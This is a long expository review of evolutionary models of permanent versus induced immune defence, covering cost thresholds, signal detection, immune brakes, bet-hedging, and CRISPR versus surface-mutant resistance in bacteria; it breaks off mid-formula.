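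Hamilton, Siva-Jothy and Boots (2008), in *Two arms are better than one*, modelled an infection inside a host with an insect-like immune system to test whether this kind of uncertainty could explain why animals have both permanent and induced defences. Variation in the parasites' growth rates was enough to favour a combination of the two, without assuming that either was more expensive. The usual explanation is that induced defences are too expensive to keep running all the time. Costs may still matter, since defence has a cost in this model, but the result makes finding both defences in an animal weak evidence that one is more expensive to maintain.

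One disadvantage of constitutive defence is that the organism must prepare it before it knows what will attack. *Which strategy the organism's defense system should adopt?* (Shudo, 2005) compares defence proteins stored in advance with those made after infection. Stored proteins act before the parasite has multiplied, but some may go to waste because the organism has little information when it makes them. This waste would raise c in the simple calculation.

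### Whether one attack predicts another

An organism gains nothing by switching its defence on and off if the threat never changes. Adler and Karban (1994), in *Defended Fortresses or Moving Targets?*, prove this for plants that compete for space while herbivores eat them at a constant rate. One level of defence lets a plant keep the most biomass under that pressure. Once plants with that level have filled the area, plants that switch to any other level grow too slowly to spread. An induced defence can persist only if it settles at the best level and stays there, which makes it no different from a permanent one. When the number of herbivores varies, plants that adjust their defence can do better if the costs are not too high.

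Adler and Karban were not convinced that plants adjust their defences to save costs. They review three experiments that measured the cost of an induced defence in plants, and only one found a loss of growth or reproduction. They propose another explanation, the "moving target", in which an attacked plant changes its chemistry in no particular direction. The change helps if the new chemistry suits the current herbivore less well than the old, even if it is no better as a defence overall. A plant that was doing badly to begin with is likely to benefit. This strategy can work even if all the chemical states cost the same, but it needs herbivores that differ in which plants they can eat.

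Variation in attacks is not always enough to make induced defence the best choice. Ito and Sakai (2009), in *Optimal defense strategy against herbivory in plants*, modelled a plant with two parts, either of which can signal the other to make defensive compounds. As in the simple calculation, having no defence was best when herbivores removed little, and constitutive defence was best when losses were larger and attacks likely. When losses were larger but attacks unlikely, induced defence was best only if one attack made another more likely, for instance because the herbivores stayed near the plant and fed on it again. If the risk stayed the same, having no defence was better.

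This seems to contradict the simple calculation, in which induced defence can pay even if attacks are independent of one another. The two differ because the calculation assumes that the response cuts short the attack that triggered it, reducing the loss from 100 to 20. A plant cannot recover a leaf that a caterpillar has already eaten, so its response helps only against later bites. Infections are closer to the calculation, because a few bacteria in a wound can multiply, and a response that starts late can still prevent most of the harm.

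How strongly to respond is a separate question. Frank (1993), in *A Model of Inducible Defense*, let hosts adjust their defence instantly to the number of parasites around them. Defence lowers the birth rate, raises the death rate and reduces the harm from each attack, all in proportion to its strength. The best response is then all or nothing. A host should defend itself fully when

P > K(1 − h) / (mg)

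and otherwise not at all. Here P is the abundance of parasites, K is the combined cost of full defence in births and deaths, m is the harm per attack and g is the share of that harm which full defence prevents. The remaining term, h, is the number of hosts as a fraction of the most the habitat can support. With the values in Frank's worked example, the threshold is 1.75 when the habitat is a fifth full and 0.44 when it is four fifths full. In a crowded habitat extra offspring have little room, so a host loses less by giving up reproduction for survival.

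The switch is sharp because the model assumes that costs and benefits rise linearly. Frank notes that curved costs and benefits could produce a graded response, and that real organisms show both patterns. The model also assumes that defences adjust instantly, which is unrealistic for spines, shells and other structures that take time to grow. Frank refers to a 1992 model by Clark and Harvell for these cases. When a defence grows slowly, its current level matches the current danger less closely. This unpredictability may lower the threshold for switching on, so that a slow defence starts at a weaker sign of danger than a fast one.

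### How often a parasite comes and how long it stays

Ito and Sakai's result shows that the timing of attacks can matter as much as their number. Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*, built a general model of immunity around these two properties. If a pathogen is absent in one generation of hosts, it appears in the next with probability α. If it is present, it disappears with probability β. The two axes of the model are:

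- Frequency, the share of generations in which the pathogen is present: α / (α + β)
- Characteristic time, which measures in generations how slowly it comes and goes: −1 / ln(1 − α − β)

How often a pathogen is present and how long it stays can vary independently. A pathogen with α = 1% and β = 4% is present in 20% of generations and stays for 25 generations on average, with a characteristic time of about 19 generations. One with α = 16% and β = 64% is also present in 20% of generations, but stays for only about one and a half on average, with a characteristic time of 0.6 generations.

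The model has three costs. An unprotected host loses 3 when the pathogen is present and nothing when it is absent. A protected host has a smaller loss when the pathogen is present, x, and an upkeep cost when it is absent. Better protection needs more upkeep, according to the formula

upkeep = (1.8 − x) / (x − 0.2)

In this model, costs reduce the population's logarithmic growth rate, so a loss of 3 leaves an infected host with about 5% of its usual offspring. At one extreme, defence has no upkeep and an attack lowers the growth rate by 1.8. At the other, the host loses 1 whether or not the pathogen comes, which Mayer and colleagues treat as fully constitutive defence.

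The best strategy in this model is the one whose population grows fastest in the long run, which may not be the one with the highest average growth per generation. Suppose that a pathogen is present in every other generation. An undefended population triples when the pathogen is absent and falls to a fifth of its size when it is present. A defended population grows by 20% every generation. The undefended population multiplies by 1.6 per generation on average, compared with 1.2 for the defended one. Yet over two generations the undefended population shrinks to 60% of its original size, while the defended one grows by 44%. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, a single very bad generation can cancel the gains of several good ones.

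*Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper, gives exact thresholds for a simple case. Each generation is dangerous with the same probability, whatever happened in the last one, and individuals are either defended or not. Let u be the number of offspring an undefended individual has in a dangerous generation, relative to a defended one. Let v be the number a defended individual has in a safe generation, relative to an undefended one. The two thresholds are

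- Lower threshold = u / [1 + (1 − u)v / (1 − v)]
- Upper threshold = 1 / [1 + (1 − u)v / (1 − v)]

When danger is rarer than the lower threshold, the population grows fastest if no individuals have the defence. When danger is more common than the upper threshold, it grows fastest if they all do. Between the two, it grows fastest if only some have it, which biologists call bet-hedging. If u = 0.2 and v = 0.9, the thresholds are 2.4% and 12.2%, and if 7% of generations are dangerous, just under half of the population should be defended. Maximising average offspring would instead mean defending no individuals when fewer than 11.1% of generations are dangerous, and all of them when more are. Bet-hedging spreads the risk of a bad generation without any individual having to detect the threat.

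In the full model, Mayer and colleagues let three features of immunity vary: how much the host devotes to upkeep, how reliably offspring inherit protection, and whether unprotected individuals gain it at random or in response to the pathogen, which has an extra cost. They then searched for the combination that gave the fastest long-run growth at each pathogen frequency and characteristic time. The best strategies fell into regimes with sharp boundaries.

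| Pathogen | Best strategy | Natural example |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and rare | Everyone inherits a defence with almost no upkeep, which grows during infection | Vertebrate immune cells that multiply when they recognise a pathogen |
| Brief and fairly common | Everyone inherits a defence with moderate upkeep | Natural killer cells, whose numbers can change with past infections |
| Brief and frequent | Everyone inherits a full constitutive defence | Receptors that recognise lipopolysaccharide |
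| Long-lasting and frequent | Individuals gain and lose protection at random | Bacteria that switch the receptors used by viruses on and off |
| Long-lasting and rare | Individuals gain protection when they meet the pathogen and pass it on | CRISPR, in which bacteria store pieces of viral DNA |
| Long-lasting and in between | Individuals gain protection at random, but more often when the pathogen is present | A mixture of the two strategies above |

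For brief pathogens, more frequent attack favours more permanent defence, as in the simple calculation, but the boundaries depend heavily on the costs. If every host inherits the defence, the cost formula above puts the change from almost no upkeep to moderate upkeep at an attack frequency of about 38%, and the change to full constitutive defence at about 71%. These are far higher than the 9% in the simple calculation, mainly because permanent defence here costs a third as much as an unprotected infection, rather than a fiftieth.

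The model may also explain why bacteria and vertebrates have such different immune systems. A virus that circulates for a few months may last for many generations of bacteria, so a bacterium's descendants are likely to benefit from inheriting its protection. The same virus would probably be gone within one generation of a long-lived vertebrate. The vertebrate's young gain more by inheriting a system that can respond to many pathogens than by inheriting protection against a virus their parents encountered.

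In simulations, Mayer and colleagues found the same regimes in populations as small as a thousand. In smaller populations, the boundaries between regimes blurred, and some bet-hedging was always useful because it helped to avoid extinction. Higher costs could also make bet-hedging worthwhile against pathogens that were present only briefly. In the model, the pathogen comes and goes at fixed rates whatever the hosts do. This is a more serious limitation, because hosts that resist infection leave fewer infected individuals to pass the pathogen on.

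### How defence changes the number of parasites

Boots and Best (2018), in *The evolution of constitutive and induced defences to infectious disease*, include this feedback. In their model, constitutive defence makes a host less likely to catch the disease, and every host that has it produces fewer young. Induced defence makes an infected host recover faster, but it also damages the host's own body, so only infected hosts bear its cost. The number of infected hosts, I, changes at the rate

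dI/dt = βSI − (b + a + r)I

where S is the number of uninfected hosts, β is the rate of transmission, b is the natural death rate, a is the extra death rate from infection and r is the recovery rate. Constitutive defence lowers β, so it can stop a host from ever becoming infected and infecting others. Induced defence raises r, which only shortens the time in which an infected host can infect others. It also raises a, through the damage it does.

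A defence that spreads through the population can make the disease rarer, which makes the defence less worth having. Boots and Best therefore look for levels of defence at which evolution stops because hosts with slightly more or slightly less defence cannot spread, rather than simply for the least costly level. To get a stable result, they assume that each extra unit of defence costs more than the last. That assumption may not hold in the red flour beetles, where most of the loss of eggs came with the smallest increase in immune activity.

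One of Boots and Best's main results is that deadlier parasites favour stronger induced defence, even though this defence makes infection deadlier still. An example with made-up numbers illustrates part of the reason. Suppose an infected host recovers at a rate of 1 and the parasite kills it at a rate of 0.5, giving it a 67% chance of recovering. If defence doubles the recovery rate but causes self-damage that raises the death rate by 0.3, that chance rises to 71%. If the parasite kills at a rate of 4 instead, the same defence raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 32%. The self-damage is the same in both cases, but a host with the deadlier parasite is much less likely to survive without the defence. Boots and Best attribute the result to a population feedback, in which changes in the number of infected hosts alter every host's risk of infection.

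If they are right, some of the harm from dangerous diseases may come from strong immune responses that evolved because the diseases were dangerous. Deadlier parasites also favoured more constitutive defence, and the ratio of constitutive to induced defence stayed roughly constant. But the balance shifted towards induced defence for castrators, which are parasites that stop their host from reproducing, like the bacterium in the water flea experiments.

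Boots and Best make strong assumptions about costs. In their model, an induced defence costs nothing to maintain, and constitutive defence never affects survival directly. They argue that many of their conclusions would hold even if using an induced defence did the host no damage. Such a defence would still have its most basic cost, the harm the parasite does before the defence takes effect (d in the simple calculation).

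Boots and Best's model also bears on why some individuals are much better defended than others. A common suggestion is that organisms must trade constitutive defence against induced defence, so different individuals reach the same protection in different ways. In the model, this trade-off could maintain a stable mixture of differently defended individuals only when more defence also reduced births or survival. Boots and Best add that conditions often favour more of one defence and less of the other, so the two can appear to trade off across populations even if neither directly limits the other.

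### When the parasite evolves too

In the 2018 model, only the host evolves. *The coevolution of parasite virulence and host investment in constitutive and induced defence* (Best, Guth and Boots, 2025) lets the parasite evolve as well. A parasite that grows faster spreads more easily but kills its host sooner, which leaves it less time to spread. Letting the parasite evolve changed several of the earlier predictions, including some about which hosts should rely on which defence.

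With parasites that do not reduce host fertility, short-lived hosts still had more of both defences than long-lived ones, and the difference was greater for constitutive defence. Long-lived hosts must maintain their defences for many years, and in these models they also live in dense populations where infection is hard to avoid. In the earlier model, constitutive defence had the larger share at every lifespan. When the parasite could evolve, long-lived hosts had relatively more induced defence. That matches a common prediction about fast- and slow-living species, but Best and colleagues call the evidence from real animals inconclusive, and Tieleman found no consistent pattern among birds.

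A greater risk of infection does not always favour stronger defence. In the simple calculation, a higher chance of attack always favours constitutive defence, because that defence works every time. In the 2025 model, constitutive defence works only partly, and at extreme population densities nearly every host becomes infected anyway. Hosts then evolve less of both defences, or "give up", as Best and colleagues put it. If the parasite castrates its hosts, however, those that gave up would have almost no young, so dense populations keep strong defences. Best and colleagues doubt that densities as extreme as those in the model occur in nature.

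Coevolution with castrators also complicates the finding that dangerous parasites favour stronger induced defence. As the hosts' natural death rate rises, the castrator evolves faster growth, and beyond a certain point the hosts evolve less induced defence because its self-damage has become too severe. This may depend on how the model combines self-damage with the harm the parasite causes. The 2018 model adds self-damage to the death rate caused by the parasite, while the 2025 model multiplies the two, so the same immune response does more damage when the parasite grows faster. Which model is more accurate probably varies between diseases, and could determine whether a strong response to a dangerous parasite is worth the self-damage.

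In *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence*, Kamiya, Oña and colleagues (2016) modelled the proteins that control an immune response. When parasites could evolve in response to the hosts, the hosts shifted from induced towards constitutive (permanent) defence. A permanent defence can protect the host during the several hours to several days that an induced response often takes.

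## Detecting the threat: delay, misses, false alarms and shutting off

An induced defence is late because a signal has to pass from the parasite to the genes that make the defence. Biologists have traced most of this route in the fruit fly's Imd pathway (short for "immune deficiency"), the same pathway that was permanently overactive in houseflies without the gene *pirk*. Asgari, Stewart and Meisel (2024), in *The role of uncertainty and negative feedback loops*, describe how it responds to bacteria in the gut:

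1. Multiplying bacteria release fragments of peptidoglycan, the mesh that forms their cell walls. The kind that activates this pathway comes from Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*.
2. The fragments bind to a receptor called PGRP-LC on the surface of the cells that line the gut.
3. Proteins gather at the inner end of the receptor. One of them, an enzyme called DREDD, cuts a protein called Relish in two.
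4. One of the pieces enters the cell's nucleus and switches on the genes for antimicrobial peptides.
5. The peptides kill bacteria.

*Excreted secreted products from the parasitic nematode Steinernema carpocapsae* reports that Imd signalling peaks about 6 hours after a challenge and Toll signalling at about 24 hours.

Relish also switches on three brakes, which act at different points. An enzyme called PGRP-LB destroys the fragments before they reach a receptor. Pirk, the protein that the houseflies lacked, removes receptors from the cell surface. The third brake, a cluster of proteins called the repressosome, competes with Relish for the stretch of DNA that controls the peptide genes. A strong signal therefore produces strong braking, which is called negative feedback.

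The receptor detects fragments of peptidoglycan, so it can trigger a response without an infection. In an experiment in *Long-Range Activation of Systemic Immunity through Peptidoglycan Diffusion in Drosophila*, placing a purified fragment on a fly's genitals was enough to switch on a peptide gene. The gene became more active in flies that made less PGRP-LB, and extra PGRP-LB suppressed it. Responding to fragments is a problem in the gut, where harmless and useful bacteria also have peptidoglycan in their walls. According to *Host-microbe interactions in the gut of Drosophila melanogaster*, brakes such as PGRP-LB are part of the reason flies tolerate these bacteria.

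Flies need to restrain their immune response even when no bacteria are present. *Inhibition of a NF-κB/Diap1 Pathway by PGRP-LF Is Required for Proper Apoptosis* describes flies without PGRP-LF, a protein that suppresses the Imd pathway in uninfected animals. These flies died earlier than normal flies even when raised free of germs. Removing DREDD, a component of the pathway, as well prevented most of the early deaths, so the overactive pathway was the main cause. Despite the constant immune activity, flies without PGRP-LF survived injected bacteria no better than normal flies and died sooner after eating the same bacteria.

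### A model of the pathway

Asgari and colleagues turned this description into nine linked equations to find out when the pathway is better than a permanent defence. The equation for the number of bacteria in the gut, B, is

change in B = bacteria swallowed + kB − AB

where k is the rate at which the bacteria multiply and A is the amount of antimicrobial peptide. The other equations describe how A changes. Fragments appear in proportion to kB, the rate at which new bacteria form, so the fly responds to growth rather than to mere presence. Bound receptors activate Relish. Relish raises the production of peptides up to a limit, and the repressosome lowers it. Each protein also breaks down at a steady rate, so the peptides disappear some time after the signal does. A fly with constitutive defence needs only the first equation, because its A never changes.

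The model then converts each fly's history into fitness:

- Induced defence: fitness = e^−(B + N + L + P + S + A)
- Constitutive defence: fitness = e^−(B + A)

Here every letter is an average over time, N is Relish, and L, P and S are PGRP-LB, Pirk and the repressosome. The cost of the induced defence includes the signalling protein, its negative regulators and the peptides, but not the receptors. The model assumes that a unit of any of these proteins costs the fly as much as a unit of bacteria. This is a strong assumption, but the results were similar when only peptides and bacteria were counted.

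These equations show why permanent protection against faster-growing bacteria lowers a fly's fitness more. If A is fixed, bacteria already in the gut die out only if A is greater than k. The slowest-growing bacteria in the study had a k of 0.1 and the fastest 0.5. A fly that always keeps A at 0.1 loses about 10% of its fitness even if it never swallows a bacterium, and one that keeps A at 0.5 loses 39%.

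Asgari and colleagues simulated flies wandering at random over a grid dotted with bacterial colonies. They ran 1,000 walks of 100,000 steps for each combination of colony density and patchiness. Induced defence usually did better than permanent defence where the colonies were clumped and their density was low to intermediate. A fly there goes for long periods without meeting bacteria and then meets many at once, so a permanent level of peptide high enough to protect the fly inside a clump would be wasted outside it.

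Faster bacterial growth generally reduced the number of environments in which induced defence did best, in line with Shudo and Iwasa's finding that fast parasites favour quick responses. But where colonies were scarce and clumped, fast growth made induced defence more advantageous, because a permanent defence strong enough to stop such bacteria would almost never be needed.

When flies moved between more than two or three environments, induced defence won in most cases, even though constitutive defence had won in each of those environments alone. For many settings, induced defence eventually won every time. A constitutive defence has only one level, and the best level for one place is too high or too low for another. If this is right, measuring infection risk at a single site could point to the wrong defence for an animal that moves between sites.

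The comparison was also somewhat unfair to induced defence. The researchers found the best fixed A for each random environment, but tuned the induced response to a regular rise and fall in bacteria because tuning it to random encounters would have taken too much computing. They also compared ready-made strategies rather than simulating evolution.

The findings from the model about the three brakes are more tentative. Stopping the signal early, with PGRP-LB and Pirk, seemed to suit slow-growing bacteria, against which a fly can safely shut down the whole pathway. The repressosome leaves Relish active, so the fly can respond again quickly, which should help against fast-growing bacteria. But in the first test, a strongly binding repressosome helped more against slow-growing bacteria. The expected pattern appeared only after the researchers halved the production of the other two brakes.

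### What errors do to the comparison

The simulated flies never know when they will next meet bacteria, but their trigger is accurate. Growing bacteria always release fragments, and nothing else does. Real triggers make errors, and these can be added to the simple cost comparison between permanent and switched-on defence. Let m be the miss rate, the share of attacks that fail to set off the trigger, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of quiet periods in which it goes off anyway. A missed attack costs the full loss D, and a false alarm costs the activation cost i. The average cost of induced defence per period becomes

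s + (1 − p)fi + p[(1 − m)(i + d) + mD]

where, as before, s is the upkeep of the sensor, p is the chance of an attack and d is the harm done during the delay. Setting this equal to c, the cost of permanent defence, gives the new switching point:

p* = (c − s − fi) / [(1 − m)(i + d) + mD − fi]

With the earlier invented numbers (c = 2, s = 0.2, i = 5, d = 15 and D = 100), errors narrow the range in which induced defence has the lowest cost.

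| Trigger | Induced defence beats no defence above | Constitutive defence beats induced defence above |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.25% | 9.0% |
| Misses 10% of attacks | 0.28% | 6.4% |
| False alarms in 2% of quiet periods | 0.37% | 8.5% |
| Both | 0.42% | 6.1% |

Misses matter most where attacks are common, because each attack is another chance to miss one. False alarms matter most where attacks are rare and nearly every period is quiet. Even a false-alarm rate of 2% produces a lot of false alarms in that case. If 1% of periods bring an attack, about 69% of all activations are false. (Designers of AI classifiers that flag suspicious requests face the same arithmetic.)

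Misses also make the switching point depend on how deadly the parasite is. D has no effect on the switching point if the trigger is perfect, but with both kinds of error, raising D from 100 to 300 lowers the switching point from 6.1% to about 3.5%. An unreliable trigger is therefore a reason to defend permanently, especially against the most dangerous parasites.

### Why a good trigger gives many false alarms

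The formula treats m and f as separate numbers, but a sensor usually has to trade one for the other. A trigger that responds to fainter signals misses fewer attacks and gives more false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains where natural selection should set the balance. If a response gives complete protection, an animal does best to respond whenever

probability of danger > cost of responding / cost of the danger without a response

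Suppose that fleeing uses 100 calories, and that failing to flee when a lion is present does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should then flee from any noise that has more than a 1% chance of coming from a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, and that these responses are still normal. Strictly, this figure applies only to noises that just reach the threshold, since louder noises are more likely to come from lions. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with alarms set off by burnt toast rather than risk missing a fire.

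The invented host in the cost comparison loses 5 by responding. If it is infected, responding saves it 85, the difference between the harm from an unchecked attack and the harm done during the delay. It should therefore respond to any sign that makes an infection more than about 6% likely.

An animal's best overall rate of false alarms depends on how well its senses separate danger from harmless events. A fuller analysis, Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, assumes that signal strength follows a bell curve for each kind of event, with a higher average for dangers. In its first example, the averages are two standard deviations apart, dangers and harmless events are equally common, and a missed danger costs ten times as much as a response. At the best threshold, the animal responds to almost 99% of dangers and 58% of harmless events, so about 37% of its responses are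 false alarms. If a miss costs a thousand times as much as a response and only one event in ten is dangerous, 89% of responses are false alarms. If the distance between the averages is then doubled, 65% of responses are still false alarms.

Nesse had no measurements of how far such curves overlap in real animals, so these percentages only illustrate the logic. The principle also depends on the response doing little harm, which is often untrue of immune responses. For responses that vary in strength, such as fever, Nesse points out that whether it is safer to overshoot or undershoot depends on which mistake is worse. If a slightly excessive response does only a little more harm but a slightly weak one can be fatal, the body should overshoot. But a very high fever can cause seizures, and when too strong a response is the more dangerous mistake, the best setting is below the level that would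 otherwise be ideal.

An animal that faces the same choice again and again may do better to respond less readily when danger is more common, contrary to another common inference from signal detection. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) show this in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, using a simulated animal that must build up ten units of energy before it can breed. Every step uses one unit, and the animal starves if it runs out. Foraging brings in two units but is fatal if a predator is there, while fleeing is safe but brings in nothing. As the chance of a predator rose from 5% to 20%, the best strategy was to flee only from stronger signals. An animal that flees can make up the lost meal later in relative safety if predators are rare, but if they are always common, fleeing just postpones the risk and leaves the animal hungrier.

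The usual rule holds again if the danger is likely to pass soon, or if fleeing does not use up the animal's reserves. When the model included deaths from other causes, animals became more cautious as predators went from rare to fairly common, but bolder again when predators were very common. Trimmer and colleagues modelled predators rather than parasites, but immune responses can also use up reserves, so an animal that lives permanently among parasites may be unable to sustain a response to every faint sign of infection.

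### Why sensitive triggers need strong brakes

An immune system can make false alarms less harmful, without making them rarer, by ending each one early. Frank and Schmid-Hempel (2019), in *Evolution of negative immune regulators*, argue that negative regulators, which act as brakes on the immune response, serve this purpose. A fast response needs a low threshold, which leads to errors. The brakes act more slowly, when there is better evidence about whether an invasion is under way, and can shut down an unnecessary response. Faster, more error-prone triggers need stronger brakes.

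Suppose a brake reduces the cost of a false alarm from 5 to 1. Under the cost formula, the host can then have false alarms in 10% of quiet periods for the same total cost as 2% before. If the more sensitive trigger misses only 2% of attacks instead of 10%, the switching point rises from 6.1% to 7.9%, closer to the 9% of a perfect trigger. This assumes that the brake never stops a response to a real infection.

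One of Frank and Schmid-Hempel's examples is cGAS, a sensor that detects double-stranded DNA. DNA in the wrong part of a cell can come from a virus, but the host's own DNA is also double-stranded, so it can easily set off a false alarm. Several mechanisms restrain the pathway that cGAS activates, but the pathway can still cause autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue.

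Parasites can also exploit the mechanisms that restrain immune responses. A parasite that can activate these mechanisms does not need to avoid detection or survive an immune attack. *Leishmania*, a single-celled parasite, uses one of them to suppress the production of molecules that cause inflammation. Some viruses interfere with the chemical changes to proteins that normally prevent unwanted immune responses, and tumours often produce the same signals that the body uses to suppress immunity.

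If such attacks are common, hosts should benefit from changing their brakes so that parasites can no longer recognise or imitate them. Frank and Schmid-Hempel therefore expect the genes for brakes to form large, fast-evolving families. They cite a comparison of 12 fruit fly species in which genes that mainly adjust the immune response showed far more evidence of natural selection for change than the average gene. Searches in fly cells have also found surprisingly many brakes on the Imd pathway.

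Frank and Schmid-Hempel also expect a system with strong triggers and strong brakes to go wrong more often than a gentler one. Triggers and brakes both vary genetically, so some individuals will inherit a sensitive trigger with a weak brake, which could help explain why immune diseases run in families. *The interplay between immunity and aging in Drosophila* lists several Imd brakes whose loss greatly shortens a fly's life, and losing *pirk* also reduced egg-laying in houseflies. These findings show that losing brakes can be harmful, but not whether parasites drive the evolution of brakes. Frank and Schmid-Hempel present their ideas as predictions, and note that few studies have looked at how quickly brakes evolve.

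### Parasites that evolve to escape detection

A parasite can also avoid triggering the defence at all. In the model in *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence*, hosts shifted towards permanent defence when parasites could evolve, but the shift depended on which part of the immune system the parasites escaped. The simulated host has a receptor that detects parasites, two effectors that kill them, and an always-active protein that can switch on the effectors even when no parasite is present. The connections between these proteins evolve, so a host population can evolve permanent defence, induced defence or a mixture.

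A general receptor or effector works weakly on every parasite, while a specific one works at full strength but only on parasites that match at least six of the ten digits in its binary code. A parasite with a random code would escape a given specific receptor about 62% of the time. In each run, 2,000 hosts and 2,000 parasites evolved for 10,000 generations. An infection could reduce a host's fitness by 99% if the host mounted no defence.

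When the effector was specific, parasites evolved a variety of codes to escape it, but the balance between permanent and induced defence stayed much the same. When the receptor was specific, hosts that met parasites often evolved more permanent defence. This difference fits the cost formula, because a parasite that the receptor cannot detect raises the miss rate m, which harms only induced defence. A parasite that resists the effector is just as hard to kill whether the host made the effector before or after the attack, so its resistance favours neither type of defence.

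The parasites evolved most strongly against the receptor when hosts depended on it most, which was when immunity was costly and the induced response was quick. They became so varied that no receptor could match them all, and hosts made up for the lost protection with permanent defence. When the delay was longer, parasites gained less by avoiding detection and became less varied, so receptors detected them more often. The induced response was therefore more active when it was slower, even though a delay makes it less useful.

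Hosts that rarely met parasites evolved to tolerate infection instead of defending themselves permanently. Their receptors were useful too rarely for natural selection to keep them matched to the parasites, and permanent defence would have done more harm than it prevented.

Hosts and parasites in the model had equal population sizes, generation times and mutation rates. Many real parasites outnumber their hosts and breed faster, which should make it easier for them to escape receptors and make the effect larger. But PGRP-LC recognises a building material that many kinds of bacteria share, so the Imd pathway is probably closer to the model's general receptor, which the parasites could not escape.

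### Random protection when signals are poor

Diversified bet-hedging, in which only some individuals have the defence, does not need a trigger. Tate and Van Cleve (2022), in *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems*, say that it is likely to evolve when the future is hard to predict and responding to it is too slow, too costly or impossible. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual has the same compromise defence, which is never the best but never disastrous.

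An earlier example can show how good a signal must be to do better than assigning the defence at random. In that example, safe and dangerous generations alternate, and a fully defended population grows by 44% over two generations. If a random quarter of each generation goes without the defence, the population grows by 57%. If everyone could detect the danger perfectly and with no loss of fitness, it would grow by 260%.

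Suppose the signal is sometimes wrong and everyone follows it. If individuals make mistakes independently, the signal needs to be right only about 53% of the time to do better than random protection (bet-hedging), because the mistakes themselves spread the risk. If everyone receives the same signal, it has to be right about 69% of the time, because a single missed threat leaves the whole population undefended. Bet-hedging is therefore most useful against threats that everyone misjudges at once, and even more useful if sensing the threat reduces fitness.

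In the model by Mayer and colleagues, the ability to gain protection in response to a pathogen reduced the growth rate, and this reduction rose faster than the chance of gaining protection. A 10% chance of gaining protection on contact reduced the growth rate by 0.02, and certainty reduced it by 1.1, over a third of the reduction caused by an unprotected infection. The benefit outweighed this reduction only against long-lasting pathogens that were fairly uncommon.

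Tate and Van Cleve suggest that bet-hedging may also occur among the cells of a single body. Helper T cells, which direct other immune cells, specialise in response to chemical signals. One type coordinates the attack on viruses and another the attack on worms, and each suppresses the other. An animal with both infections produces conflicting signals, and a long worm infection can leave it poorly prepared for other parasites. Keeping a few cells of the "wrong" type would slow the response to the main infection but prevent a very slow response to the next one. *Beyond canonical homeostasis* likewise interprets randomness in what immune cells become as bet-hedging.

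Variation between cells does not by itself prove bet-hedging, however. Some B cells, for example, release crude antibodies at once while others take time to refine theirs. Tate and Van Cleve do not count this as bet-hedging, because the early antibodies fight the infection until the refined ones are ready. Bet-hedging has to lower an animal's average success while making disasters rarer, and few researchers have measured both. Macrophages, cells that swallow microbes, digest them in compartments that vary in acidity, possibly because microbes differ in how much acid they can survive. When Tate and Van Cleve wrote, this was the only candidate for bet-hedging in the immune system that researchers had specifically tested.

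## What evolves when exposure to parasites rises

Models of immune defence generally predict that frequent attack favours permanent (constitutive) defence and rare attack favours induced defence. Researchers test this by exposing populations to parasites for many generations and seeing which defence evolves. So far, populations have changed in the predicted direction. Bacteria exposed to many viruses and fruit flies attacked by wasps in every generation both evolved more permanent defence. The flies also kept their induced defences, however, and in bacteria the outcome depends on which defence arises first and which virus attacks, as well as on exposure.

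### Two ways for a bacterium to resist a virus

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which can infect human lungs, has thin surface hairs called pili. The virus DMS3vir gets inside the bacterium by attaching to these hairs. One strain of the bacterium, PA14, can evolve resistance to the virus in two ways. One is a mutation that alters or removes the pili, so the virus can't attach. These "surface mutants" are always protected, but they also lose the pili's functions, such as helping them stick to surfaces.

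The other defence is CRISPR, in which the bacterium copies short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, into its own genome. If the same virus injects its DNA again, proteins guided by the matching spacer cut that DNA. The bacterium's descendants inherit the spacers. In PA14, this immunity does not detectably reduce the bacterium's fitness until a virus infects the cell.

In *Parasite Exposure Drives Selective Evolution of Constitutive versus Inducible Defense*, Westra, van Houte and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction with this pair of defences. Natural selection favoured bacteria with CRISPR immunity when viruses were scarce, but shifted towards surface mutants as viruses became more common.

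Bacteria in nutrient-poor medium also relied more on CRISPR. *Phage susceptibility to a minimal, modular synthetic CRISPR-Cas system in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gives two possible reasons: these bacteria divide less, so fewer surface mutations arise, and they may also face fewer viruses. Only the second reason concerns exposure, and Chabas, van Houte and colleagues (2016) provide some support for it in *Immigration of susceptible hosts triggers the evolution of alternative parasite defence strategies*. They kept adding unprotected bacteria to evolving populations, which gave the virus more cells to infect. At high rates of immigration, the populations switched from CRISPR to surface mutation.

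### Why infection makes CRISPR costly

CRISPR cannot act until viral DNA is already inside the cell. Meaden, Capria and colleagues (2020), in *Phage gene expression and host responses lead to infection-dependent costs*, added ten million virus particles to PA14 cultures every day for 30 days. CRISPR immunity spread first, and then surface mutants steadily took over. The researchers tested three explanations for CRISPR's disadvantage:

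- **Attacks on the bacterium's own DNA.** A cell might copy a piece of its own genome by mistake and then cut itself. Only about 0.007% of cells seemed to do this, and bacteria that could not gain new spacers did worse, not better.
- **The expense of a stronger response.** Infected cells did not increase the activity of their CRISPR genes.
- **Damage before the virus is destroyed.** Viral genes were active in immune cells, at about a fifth of their level in unprotected ones. When the researchers put one of these genes into uninfected bacteria, growth slowed by about 13%.

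The third explanation fits best. However, the 13% comes from a gene that the researchers switched on artificially, so it does not measure the cost of an ordinary infection. If the researchers are right, most of CRISPR's cost comes from harm that the parasite does during the delay.

This harm affects some cells more than others. In *Phage provoke growth delays and SOS response induction despite CRISPR-Cas protection*, Pons, Łapińska and colleagues (2025) filmed individual bacteria in channels a thousandth of a millimetre wide while viruses flowed past. Bacteria with CRISPR immunity survived as well as surface mutants, but at high virus doses some of the CRISPR-immune bacteria stopped dividing, grew into long filaments and switched on the SOS response, an emergency reaction to damaged DNA. Surface mutants did not have these growth problems. The researchers filmed most combinations of bacterium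 and virus only once, but filmed those with CRISPR-immune bacteria twice.

A model in Watson, Pursey and colleagues (2023), in *Transient eco-evolutionary dynamics early in a phage epidemic*, expresses the difference between the two costs:

- Growth of surface mutants = r × e^(−c)
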